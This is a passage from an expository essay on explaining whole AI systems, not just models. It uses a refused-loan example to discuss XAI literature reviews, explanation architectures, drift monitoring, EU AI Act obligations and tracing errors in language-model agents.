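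The Lund figures don't show that researchers pay more attention to deployment than to explaining models. Deployment comes first on either measure, so the number of topics can't be the only reason for its lead. But the reviewers chose their topics after seeing in preliminary searches where research was concentrated. Their topics under model development were choosing between models, testing robustness and detecting bias. None covered the basic task of explaining a trained model's predictions, which is what most of the papers reviewed by Nauta and colleagues do.

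The reviewers also checked whether each study connected its explanations to other phases, and most did not. Researchers who did make a connection usually described how an earlier step, such as filling in missing data, affected a later one. They rarely described how a problem discovered in use should lead to changes in the data or the model. Tomar and colleagues were an exception. They used heatmaps to decide which of several forecasting models should take over as new data arrived.

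### Explanations in deployment and explanations of the deployed system

An explanation given during deployment can still be only about the model, so deployment can be the most studied phase even though few methods explain the deployed system. If the bank shows Shapley values to a loan officer during a real decision, a study of this would count as deployment research. About 30 of the 219 papers in the Lund review concern such decision support. The Shapley values still describe only *f*, not the feed from the credit bureau, the rule that enters a 0 or the choice of 0.85 as the cut-off.

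Monitoring comes closer to explaining the system. Duckworth and colleagues used explanations to show how the patients arriving at an emergency department changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The bank could monitor its inputs in the same way. If the share of applicants without a long credit history jumped from 40% to 60% in one morning, someone would probably check the feed. The jump would show that something was wrong, but not which applicants the bank had wrongly refused.

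The work most useful to the applicant is in the part of the review on data handling. Song and colleagues explain why a value is missing. In one of their examples, a customer's ID is missing because a transaction broke the rule that every transaction must be linked to a customer. The bank might similarly tell the applicant, "Your credit history is missing because the credit bureau did not reply, and our software entered 0."

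But the reviewers found that research on data quality was largely disconnected from the explanations users see. At the bank, an engineer might know why H was 0 and an analyst might know that H decided the case, but the applicant would need both facts.

### Possible causes

The Lund reviewers suggest several reasons for this separation, but give no data to support them. Their suggestions and some other likely causes differ in how much evidence they have:

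| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers define the field as explaining models | Strong as an account of what reviews find, weak as an account of what researchers choose |
| Public datasets come without a surrounding system | Mostly conjecture |
| Journals and conferences reward new methods | Indirect |
| Research communities are separate | The communities exist, but their effect is unmeasured |
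| There is no standard format for passing explanations on | Mostly conjecture, with a partial counterexample |
| The benefits of explaining a system are hard to measure | Some |

Systematic reviews cover mostly research on models partly because reviewers select for it. Nauta and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues included only papers on explaining machine-learning models. A paper on tracing a refused loan to a failed data feed would not have qualified for either review.

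The idea of an explanation was once broader. Nauta and colleagues based their definition partly on work by van Lent and colleagues, for whom an ideal explanation traced the path from the user's order, through the AI's knowledge and reasoning, to its behaviour. In the bank's case, such an explanation would start with the application, before the software converted it into ones and zeros.

A wider definition may not be enough to change what researchers do. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes the field as explaining the outputs of AI systems, but it describes explanations as showing how a system got from a specific input to a specific output, with SHAP and counterfactuals as examples. If the "input" is the row of ones and zeros that reaches the model, the error happened before the explanation begins. Reviewers' definitions can be only part of the cause, because the Lund reviewers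 included explanations of data processing and operational decisions and still found that most studies stayed within one phase.

Researchers who apply AI to practical problems also tend to treat explainability as a property of the model. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, examined 187 application papers in which researchers used post-hoc methods and called their models explainable. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations. Evaluation was less common in papers that relied on the SHAP library (10 of 102) than in those that proposed a new explanation method (16 of 49).

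Mainali and Weber searched for papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, so their results can't show how common these tools are. The results do suggest that many researchers stop once a tool has produced an explanation. SHAP needs only a model and some inputs, which every project has. No equally convenient library can trace an input back through a bank's software, which differs from bank to bank.

The lack of suitable public data could have a similar effect. A public loan dataset is a finished table in which every H is already 0 or 1. It doesn't include the feed, the fill-in rule or the letters to applicants, so a researcher who has only the table can't explain them. Even research on missing data often starts from such tables. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, for example, tested fixed rates of missing data on a public table of glass samples. This makes the results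 easy to compare, but a real feed may fail for all of one bureau's customers at once.

This cause is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Nauta and colleagues recorded whether each paper used images, text or tables, but not whether the data came from a working system. A reviewer could record that too and check whether researchers with access to a working system explain more of it.

The Lund reviewers also blame academic incentives that favour new methods over work that connects the parts of a system. The best available figure is from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who found that 77% of recent papers at three leading conferences proposed new methods. This figure can't show whether the conferences favoured such papers, because it covers only accepted work. If 77% of submissions also proposed new methods, those papers were accepted at the same rate as the rest. Showing that the incentive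 exists would require comparing acceptance rates for different kinds of paper, or researchers' accounts of why they chose their topics.

There is better evidence that research communities are separate. The Lund reviewers say work on explanations is divided between specialists in data engineering, machine learning and MLOps. Moshkovitz and colleagues say researchers in human-computer interaction routinely ask what a person will do with an explanation, while machine-learning researchers often don't. Software engineers have their own literature on explainable systems, with its own definitions. None of this shows that the separation caused the focus on models. Researchers who already wanted to study models may instead have settled in the same field. A study of who cites whom could at least show how isolated the groups are.

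### Passing explanations through a pipeline

The Lund reviewers also suggest that explanations have no standard format for passing them from one part of a system to the next. At the bank, the feed's log might contain an error code while the explanation method produces three decimal numbers, with no common format that would let software combine the two.

Researchers have already solved the problem for some pipelines, though. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats a pipeline as a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. The method scores the inputs of the last function, then divides each score among the inputs of the function before it, and continues back to the start. At every stage, the scores must add up to the difference between the actual output and the output for a comparison case.

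For the refused loan, the comparison could be the same applicant on a day when the feed worked:

| Step | Comparison case | What happened | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores the applicant | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 to H |
| The software sets H | 1 | 0 | All of H's −0.10 to the failed connection |

The result identifies the real cause, but only because somebody wrote the software's rule as a function with the state of the connection as an input. The result also depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If that person had no strengths, H would be 0 in both cases, and the failed connection would get no score.

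The technique therefore shows that the mathematics doesn't require a focus on single models, but it leaves open how to include a step that nobody has modelled, such as a manager's choice of cut-off or a clerk's typing error.

### Measuring the benefit

A researcher can run a deletion test on the bank's formula in seconds. Measuring the benefit of an explanation that covers the feed would take much longer, because failures that change a decision may be rare.

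Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a year, the feed fails for 1 in 500, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The feed then fails 20 times a year. It changes the decision only for applicants who have all three strengths, who are one in eight:

wrong refusals per year = 10,000 × 1/500 × 1/8 = 2.5

An experiment on whether a new kind of explanation helped the bank's officers would take decades to collect a hundred cases. The bank could speed this up by making the feed fail on purpose in a test copy of its system, then checking whether officers found the cause. Most academic researchers couldn't do this because they don't have a working copy of the system.

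The Lund reviewers also think the benefits of connecting explanations across a system are hard to measure, and research on whole systems gives this some support. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed work on machines and software that explain their own behaviour, and found no standard way to evaluate this ability. The lack of a standard may have other causes, though, since the field is young.

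### Methods before aims

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue more generally that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it works. As a result, researchers can't easily compare findings or build on them. Of the 617 papers the team sampled, only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. About 20% emphasized theory, but the theory usually concerned side issues.

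One symptom is that many methods have settings with no clear meaning. LIME's users, for example, must choose how to weight the altered inputs, but nobody has specified what question each choice answers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want papers to define their aim, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use for the explanation and evaluate it there. They don't ask researchers to stop developing methods, but they do ask conference reviewers to treat work on fitting explanations into human-centred systems as a contribution in its own right.

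Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to three objections. One is that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should drop them and look for better ones, rather than waste effort building a theory on them. They reply that by "foundations" they mean clear goals and tests that future methods would also have to meet, not theorems about current methods.

Another objection is that quick experiments help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. The team accepts that ad hoc methods can produce results faster, but argues that clear principles will reduce the effort wasted on dead ends. They can't yet show that this prediction is right.

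The last objection is that theory often follows practice. People built successful neural networks before they understood why the networks worked, so agreement on the aims of XAI might also emerge from trying things out. The team replies that deep learning researchers could see predictions getting better, while XAI has no such clear signal of progress. The loan example supports this reply, since an explanation can get the best possible score in a test and still miss the reason for the refusal.

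However, putting aims first would not by itself move researchers from models to systems. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as a good example of a precise aim. Yet this method, which produced the advice that the applicant acquire a long credit history, treats the input as given.

They also complain that most methods don't specify what anyone can change in response to an explanation, or who is allowed to change it. The applicant can dispute a record, an engineer can repair the feed, and a loan officer may be able to overrule the score. If the bank based its explanations on what each of these people could do, it would need to explain more than the formula.

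### Research on explaining whole systems

Software engineers have worked on explaining whole systems for years, so the claim that researchers explain only models is too broad. Using a car's navigation system as an example, Bohlender and Köhl define explainability in terms of the system, the aspect that needs explaining, the people who need the explanation and the means of producing it. The means can be the system itself, another program or a human expert. By this definition, the bank could make the refusal explainable without an XAI method if an employee could read the feed's log and tell the applicant what had happened.

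They also require that people understand the matter, not just feel that they do. Being able to act on what they read is not enough, because an engineer may be able to install a ready-made fix without understanding the fault.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares and combines several such definitions. It defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding, in a given context and for a given goal. It also separates the system that gives the explanation from the system being explained. In the paper's example, a smart-home app explains what a coffee machine did, and the user may read the explanation elsewhere, long after failing to get a coffee. A loan applicant is in a similar position when a letter arrives days after the connection failed. Leue and colleagues conclude that the field still has no generally applicable definition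 or development guide.

Software engineers often treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, a quality the whole program should have, such as speed or security. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) describes a way to turn users' comments into such requirements and then into explanations. People generally preferred requirements written by humans, which they found more relevant and correct. But starting from complaints could help the bank find a fault outside the model. If several customers with old accounts wrote that the bank had refused them for lack of a credit history, the complaints would point to the feed, even though the model was working as designed.

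The most ambitious work concerns systems that explain themselves while they run. Beyer and colleagues describe a framework called MAB-EX, which has four steps. Here is how it might handle the refused loan:

| Step | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Record every request to the credit bureau and every reply |
| Analyse | Notice that one reply is missing and that the software entered 0 |
| Build | Connect the missing reply to H, the score of 0.80 and the refusal |
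| Explain | Tell the applicant in plain words and send the engineer the error code |

This is the explanation the applicant needed, but there is little evidence that such systems work in practice. Beyer and colleagues found 507 papers, kept 105 after screening, and judged that only 24 were about self-explanation as they define it. Most of the 24 described concepts or early prototypes. For instance, Ziesche and colleagues trained a network to detect unusual behaviour in a model car and match it to a list of known causes. Other teams used a smart home or a driving simulator.

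The figure of 24 depends heavily on the definition. Beyer and colleagues require a system to explain its behaviour while running and to give the behaviour, the reason for it and the important factors together. They excluded every method based on LIME or SHAP because a ranking of features doesn't meet that definition. Their search also required words such as "self-explaining" or "self-diagnosis", so it would have missed many papers in which an engineer or a separate tool explains a system.

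A few XAI researchers are also moving toward explaining more of the system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* proposes explanations for six parts of the work: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and how people receive the results. A language model would then adapt the explanations to each reader. This covers more of the system than SHAP does, but the language model would be another component that could make mistakes.

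### When the model is the right thing to explain

Often an explanation only needs to cover the model. A developer who suspects that an image classifier relies on snow to recognize wolves needs to examine just the classifier. Scientists who study how neural networks compute their outputs are also right to look only at the networks. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt this research from their criticism when its main goal is scientific understanding.

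Studying a model on its own also makes experiments easier to interpret. If a researcher changed the data feed, the rule for filling in missing values and the model all at once, they couldn't tell which change had affected the decision. A bank that uses the same model for car loans and mortgages can also apply what it learns about the model to both, even if the surrounding software differs.

The inputs may well be correct for most applicants. If the feed fails for 1 in 500, the other 499 can get an accurate account of how their credit history affected the decision without any mention of the feed. Describing every data source and software rule would make their letters longer and harder to understand. Beyer and colleagues similarly argue that, in general, a complete explanation would be a report of everything the system did, so a useful one has to leave things out.

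When something outside the model fails, people still need to understand the model to know whether the failure changed the decision. Equifax was right that a wrong score doesn't always do so. The failed connection changed the decision for this applicant because H was worth 0.10 and the score was only 0.05 below the cut-off. If the applicant had also lacked a steady job, the correct score would have been 0.50, and the bank would still have refused. An explanation of the system therefore includes how the model works, where its inputs came from and what happened to its output.

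How far beyond the model the bank needs to look depends on where its errors arise. To find out, it could take 300 refusals at random, compare every input with the original records and recalculate the scores. If it found 15 wrong inputs, the data feed would deserve more attention than the choice between SHAP and LIME. If it found none, the error rate could still be up to about 1% at 95% confidence, or 100 in every 10,000 refusals.

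## What explaining a system in use requires

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) found that organizations using explanation methods mostly used them to check their own models, not to explain decisions to the people affected. The study drew on interviews with about thirty people at about twenty organizations, around half of them companies and half universities or non-profits. Engineers were the most common users of explanations, and they mainly wanted to find faults in a model. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five served engineers, the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people whose loans or posts the models evaluated.

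The interviews suggest several reasons. Explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern. Some organizations therefore had experts check explanations before users saw them. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and others could reveal private data. Organizations also had no clear way to decide why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said senior managers had pushed for them, and in some places they became a formality.

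These interviews took place before large language models were widely used. Most of the organizations also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than a typical company.

More recent evidence comes from the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which most people had used feature attribution and about half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented. They also described their aims, difficulties and results:

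| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Wanted to understand patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Wanted to increase trust | 58.8% |
| Wanted to debug a model | 52.9% |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 8.8% |
| Had difficulty explaining the results to end users | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into a workflow | 38.2% |
| Found explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 76.5% |

Only 34 people answered, so each answer accounts for about three percentage points. The 38.2% who had trouble with workflows were 13 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 55%. People who liked explanations may also have been more willing to answer.

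The helpfulness figure needs particular caution. Twenty-six people found explanations at least moderately helpful, but 15 did not know how to check the quality of explanations, so at least seven people must be in both groups. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

### The parts of an explanation service

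Fitting explanations into a workflow is partly a software problem. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, propose a reference architecture for it, a general plan that developers can adapt to their own systems. It has five parts:

| Part | What it does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model services | Run the model and identify its version | Return 0.80 and the version of the formula behind it |
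| Data services | Store and check data, and keep past explanations | Keep the credit bureau's reply, the value of H and the explanation |
| Explanation services | Calculate explanations | Produce Shapley values or a counterfactual |
| User interfaces | Show explanations and accept requests | Give officers a screen and applicants a letter |
| Orchestration and governance | Pass requests between the other parts, control access and keep an audit log | Decide who may see the applicant's full record |

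Labarta and colleagues credit Core and colleagues with a modular design from 2006 that kept reasoning, logging and interaction separate. Models now change much more often than they did then, so it is important to track versions.

Suppose the applicant complains three months after the refusal. By then the bank has retrained its model, and low debt adds 0.25 instead of 0.20. The same application would now score 0.85, enough for approval. If an employee ran SHAP on the current model, the result would explain this new score instead of the one that led to the refusal.

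The bank therefore needs to keep the old model, the input, the explanation it gave at the time and the settings of the explanation method. The settings matter because, as shown earlier, the same score can produce a positive value for the applicant's job or a negative value for the missing credit history, depending on the baseline.

Speed matters when people ask follow-up questions. Labarta and colleagues cite research on human-computer interaction that found a system should respond within about a second to avoid interrupting someone's train of thought. Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 facts requires more than a million scores, which would take about 105 seconds at 10,000 scores a second. That delay is acceptable for a letter that can wait until the next morning, but too long for an officer discussing an application with a customer. To answer faster, the bank could use an approximation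 or calculate the values in advance.

Labarta and colleagues split the work this way in SemanticLens, a tool for exploring models that process images. It analyses the network's components in advance, so users can search them by typing a word such as "watermark". In one example, a model failed to recognize a melanoma after someone added the word "regular" to the photo. When the user found and suppressed a component that responded to text in images, the prediction changed back to melanoma.

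### Who may see what

A bank can't show everyone the full record, because explanations can leak information about other people. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle*, the scoping review from Lund University, describes attacks that use explanations to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Counterfactuals carry an extra risk. Goethals and colleagues showed that when one is close to a real person's record, an attacker may be able to infer something sensitive about that person.

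For example, the bank might explain a refusal by showing the most similar applicant it had approved. In a small town, the rejected applicant might recognize a neighbour. The bank could instead use its formula to generate a counterfactual, such as "with a long credit history, you would have got the loan", which would not expose anyone's record.

Masking the data can reduce the risk but also make the explanation worse. The Lund reviewers cite an experiment by Bozorgpanah and colleagues in which masking made Shapley values less stable and less accurate. Access rules avoid some of this trade-off because the bank can give engineers detailed explanations and customers simpler ones.

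### Finding the failed feed

In the loan example, data services are the part that could have exposed the failed connection to the credit bureau. Labarta and colleagues include in this part data validation, which checks values for errors, and lineage tracking, which links each explanation to the data behind it and to measures of that data's quality.

The bank would have to put the validation in the right place. A check on the finished row, J = 1, D = 1 and H = 0, would find nothing wrong, because 0 is an allowed value. The check has to run before the software replaces the missing reply with a 0, or the software has to mark that 0 as its own. A useful record of the refusal might look like this:

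| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau's reply | None, connection failed |
| Credit history (H) | 0, entered by the bank's software |
| Model version and score | Version 4, 0.80 |
| Cut-off | 0.85 |
| Explanation | H lowered the score by 0.10 compared with an approved applicant |
| Who made the decision | Software, without review by an officer |

The bank could then hold a case for an employee whenever the software filled in a value and another possible value would change the decision. It would hold this case, because H = 1 would raise the score to 0.90.

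The rule would create very little work. With the earlier figures of 10,000 applications a year and a failure rate of 1 in 500, the feed fails 20 times a year. Five of those 20 applicants have both a steady job and low debt, so only their decisions depend on H. Employees would look up five credit histories a year and prevent an average of 2.5 wrong refusals.

X-SYS would not do all this by itself, because the explanation methods that Labarta and colleagues list are for models. The bank would have to add the feed, the cut-off and the officer's decision. There is also little evidence yet that the architecture works well. The team has built one system with it, but has not measured how that system performs under realistic load or tested whether the architecture helps developers. They acknowledge that X-SYS gives limited guidance on security and privacy.

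### What officers and applicants see

Bhatt and colleagues found engineers using explanations, but researchers have designed explanation interfaces mostly for other people. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 146 papers on how to present explanations. Of the interfaces they classified by audience, 48 were for experts in a field such as medicine, 38 were for non-experts, 22 were for AI experts and 21 had no stated audience. Health was the most common field, with 38, followed by finance and economics, with 20.

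Cappuccio and colleagues counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. An interactive interface lets people respond to an explanation, for example by asking for more detail or changing an input. But Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, cite two earlier reviews as evidence that static explanations are still more common. Much of the difference probably comes from the search terms. Cappuccio and colleagues required every paper to contain "interface" or a word beginning with "interact", which would have favoured interactive designs.

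According to one of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe, the most common interactive functions let people get clarification or simulate a change. A loan officer could switch H to 1 to simulate a long credit history and see the score rise to 0.90. If the screen also showed "no reply from the credit bureau" next to H, the officer would know that the value might be wrong and that correcting it could reverse the decision. Without that note, the simulation would lead to the same misleading advice as the counterfactual.

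Eighty of the papers that Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed present an interface and give design guidelines. Their common recommendations are to use plain language, let people choose how much detail they see, show how uncertain the model is, and include information about the case next to the explanation. This advice is sensible, but much of it comes from lessons researchers drew from testing their own designs. It does not show which features lead to better decisions.

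Part of the problem is what these studies measure. They most often measured trust (33 studies), understandability (30) and usability (24). Only 14 measured how well people performed a task. The Lund reviewers similarly found that researchers often tested whether people understood an explanation but rarely whether they could act on it or correct the system, even though an applicant whose record is wrong needs a way to correct it more than a clearer chart.

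### Monitoring with explanations

Monitoring means collecting data from a running system to check that it still works as expected. It can reveal data drift, a change in the inputs, such as a rise in the number of loan applicants with high debts. It can also reveal concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For example, people with steady jobs might start to default more often than they used to.

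Some data scientists wanted explanations for this purpose before they had any explanation tools. In a separate set of about twenty interviews, Bhatt and colleagues heard from an organization that could measure how much each feature had drifted but also wanted to know which features affected the model most.

The bank can combine the two by hand. Suppose half of all applicants have each of the three strengths, independently of the others. Low debt then adds 0.25 to the average score, because it is worth 0.20 to everyone and another 0.10 to the half with steady jobs. A long credit history adds 0.10. If the share of applicants with one of these strengths fell from 50% to 40%, the average score would change as follows:

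fall in average score = fall in share × average effect of the feature

low debt: 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025

long credit history: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010

By this measure, the change in debt is two and a half times as important as the change in credit histories. But the bank approves only applicants with all three strengths, so either change would lower the approval rate from 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) to 10% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). If the bank ranked its alerts by how much each change affected the score, it would rank the change in credit histories too low, so its monitoring has to take account of the cut-off as well as the model.

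Drift monitoring would also miss occasional failures of the credit bureau's feed. If the feed failed for 1 applicant in 500, the share with a long credit history would fall from 50% to 49.9%, too small a change to notice. Monitoring can detect a failure that affects everyone on one morning, but finding these isolated failures requires a record of each application.

Explanations of the model's scores are little help with concept drift. If steady jobs no longer predicted repayment, the model would still add 0.30 for them, and the Shapley values would look the same. To notice the change, the bank would have to compare predictions with repayments, which might take years. The Lund reviewers describe a method by Koebler and colleagues that attributes changes in a model's performance to particular features. This could help a team repair the cause of a problem instead of retraining the model by default.

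There is little evidence about how well monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 academic sources and 57 from outside academic publishing. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use.

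Naveed and colleagues divide a system into layers, including data preparation, prediction, computing infrastructure and the application that uses the results. Most monitoring focuses on prediction, where teams may track changes in feature attributions. No source covered the whole system. The bank's error began during data preparation and caused harm when the application sent a refusal, so a team that monitored only predictions could easily miss it.

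### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the bank would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems if it operated in the EU. The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them, and a bank that builds and uses its own system is both.

Five articles are especially relevant to explanations. The Lund reviewers judged how closely the research they had collected matched each one:

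| Article | What it asks for | Match with research | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs of the system's operation | Highly limited | Researchers do not systematically log explanations |
| 13, transparency | Enough information for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly | Moderate but uneven | Transparency remains a concept, with no lasting record of explanations |
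| 14, human oversight | People who can interpret the output correctly and oversee the system | Largely unexplored | Explanations inform a decision but come with no way to intervene |
| 72, monitoring after release | Continued monitoring by the provider | Mostly absent | Explanations have no link to this monitoring |
| 86, right to explanation | A clear explanation for a person affected by a decision | Largely conceptual and indirect | Explanations rarely help people challenge or change the result |

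The ratings are the reviewers' judgements of research papers, most of which predate the Act. They do not measure companies' compliance. Monitoring is one of the most studied uses of explanations in the same review, but on Article 72 the reviewers object that researchers usually explain a particular drift or anomaly without building the explanation into an ongoing monitoring process that someone could audit.

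Transparency got the best rating, perhaps because many explanation methods arguably help someone interpret an output. But a list of Shapley values satisfies only part of Article 13. According to Sovrano and colleagues, providers must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its abilities and limits, and the arrangements for human oversight. In the bank's case, the instructions should cover what the software does when a credit bureau fails to reply.

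Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes furthest beyond explaining the model. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Explaining only the model's output is not enough, because it leaves out the system's role.

Suppose two applicants each score 0.80 and have identical Shapley values. The bank's software refuses one automatically. A loan officer handles the other, reads a letter from the applicant's employer, and decides that the job is less secure than it looked. Any method that explains only the score would give both the same explanation. Under Article 86, their explanations should differ, because the AI system made one decision and only informed the other.

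An applicant rejected by an automated system might receive this letter: "Our software scored your application 0.80 and refused it because the score was below 0.85. No employee reviewed the decision. The score was low mainly because we had no record of a long credit history." This letter describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The letter still omits the failed connection. Lawyers could argue over whether that counts as a main element of the decision, but there is a good case for including it. Sovrano and colleagues note that the explanation should help people exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision, which is much easier for an applicant who knows that the bank never received the credit record. Advice on how to get approved next time would be useful, but Article 86 does not explicitly require it.

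### When the rules apply

The EU's main rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products.

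The start date for Articles 72 and 86 is less clear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article on dates, which postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 12 to 14. Articles 72 and 86 are outside them, so they seem to apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, both articles concern high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the two articles probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

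Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which Bhatt and colleagues cite, applicants in the EU are already entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

Companies also lack detailed guidance on how to comply with the AI Act. If a company follows one of the EU's harmonised standards, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, and the rest were still in development. Sovrano and colleagues have scored explanation methods for how well they might support compliance, but they warn that a high score does not prove that a system complies.

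### Systems built from language models and tools

An AI agent is typically a language model that plans a task and uses other software. Its decisions can be harder to explain because it may take many steps to reach them. Naveed and colleagues include such agents in their review, which is about monitoring rather than explanation. They describe the kind of record an explanation would need, the agent's trajectory, which covers its plans, its use of memory and tools, and the steps that led to the result.

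Suppose the bank replaced the software that collects applicants' data with an agent. Its trajectory for the refused loan might look like this:

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the application | Steady job and low debt |
| 2 | Asked the credit bureau for the applicant's record | The request timed out |
| 3 | Wrote a note for later steps | "No credit history found" |
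| 4 | Sent J = 1, D = 1 and H = 0 to the scoring model | 0.80 |
| 5 | Wrote to the applicant | "You need a longer credit history" |

Someone who checked only the letter would find it clear and consistent with the score, but would miss the mistake at step 3, when the agent treated a missing reply as a missing credit history. Naveed and colleagues warn that checking the final response can also miss endless loops, unnecessary or invalid tool calls, and correct answers reached through unsafe actions.

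The trajectory shows what the agent did, but not why it wrote that note. The bank could ask the agent, but like any language model's, its answer might not match the computation that produced the note. It would be better to replace the timed-out request with the real credit record and run the later steps again. A language model can respond differently each time, so the bank would need to run each version many times. If the agent refused the loan in 20 out of 20 runs with the time-out but only 1 out of 20 with the record, the time-out almost certainly caused the refusal.

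To run this test, the bank would need to have stored the tool's reply, the agent's notes and the exact version of the language model. It should also use a test copy of the system, so that the agent doesn't send the applicant 40 letters.

Splitting the work between several agents makes the cause harder to trace. One agent might collect the data, another decide on the loan and a third write the letter. The second agent would receive "no credit history found" with nothing to suggest an error. Its trajectory would contain no mistake, so the bank would have to link all three agents' records for that application to find the cause.

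Explaining a language model that searches for documents before answering requires a similar separation of steps. If the bank's chatbot gave a customer the wrong rule about mortgages, the search might have missed the right document, or the model might have misread it. Naveed and colleagues say teams must assess the search and the answer separately to distinguish these cases. A heatmap of the words in the retrieved text could not show that the right document was missing.

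Researchers have published little evidence on how well monitoring tools work for these systems. For generative AI, Naveed and colleagues found mostly non-academic material and vendors' claims. Before buying a tool, the bank could ask the vendor for results from live use, including how often the tool helped engineers find the step that caused a mistake.
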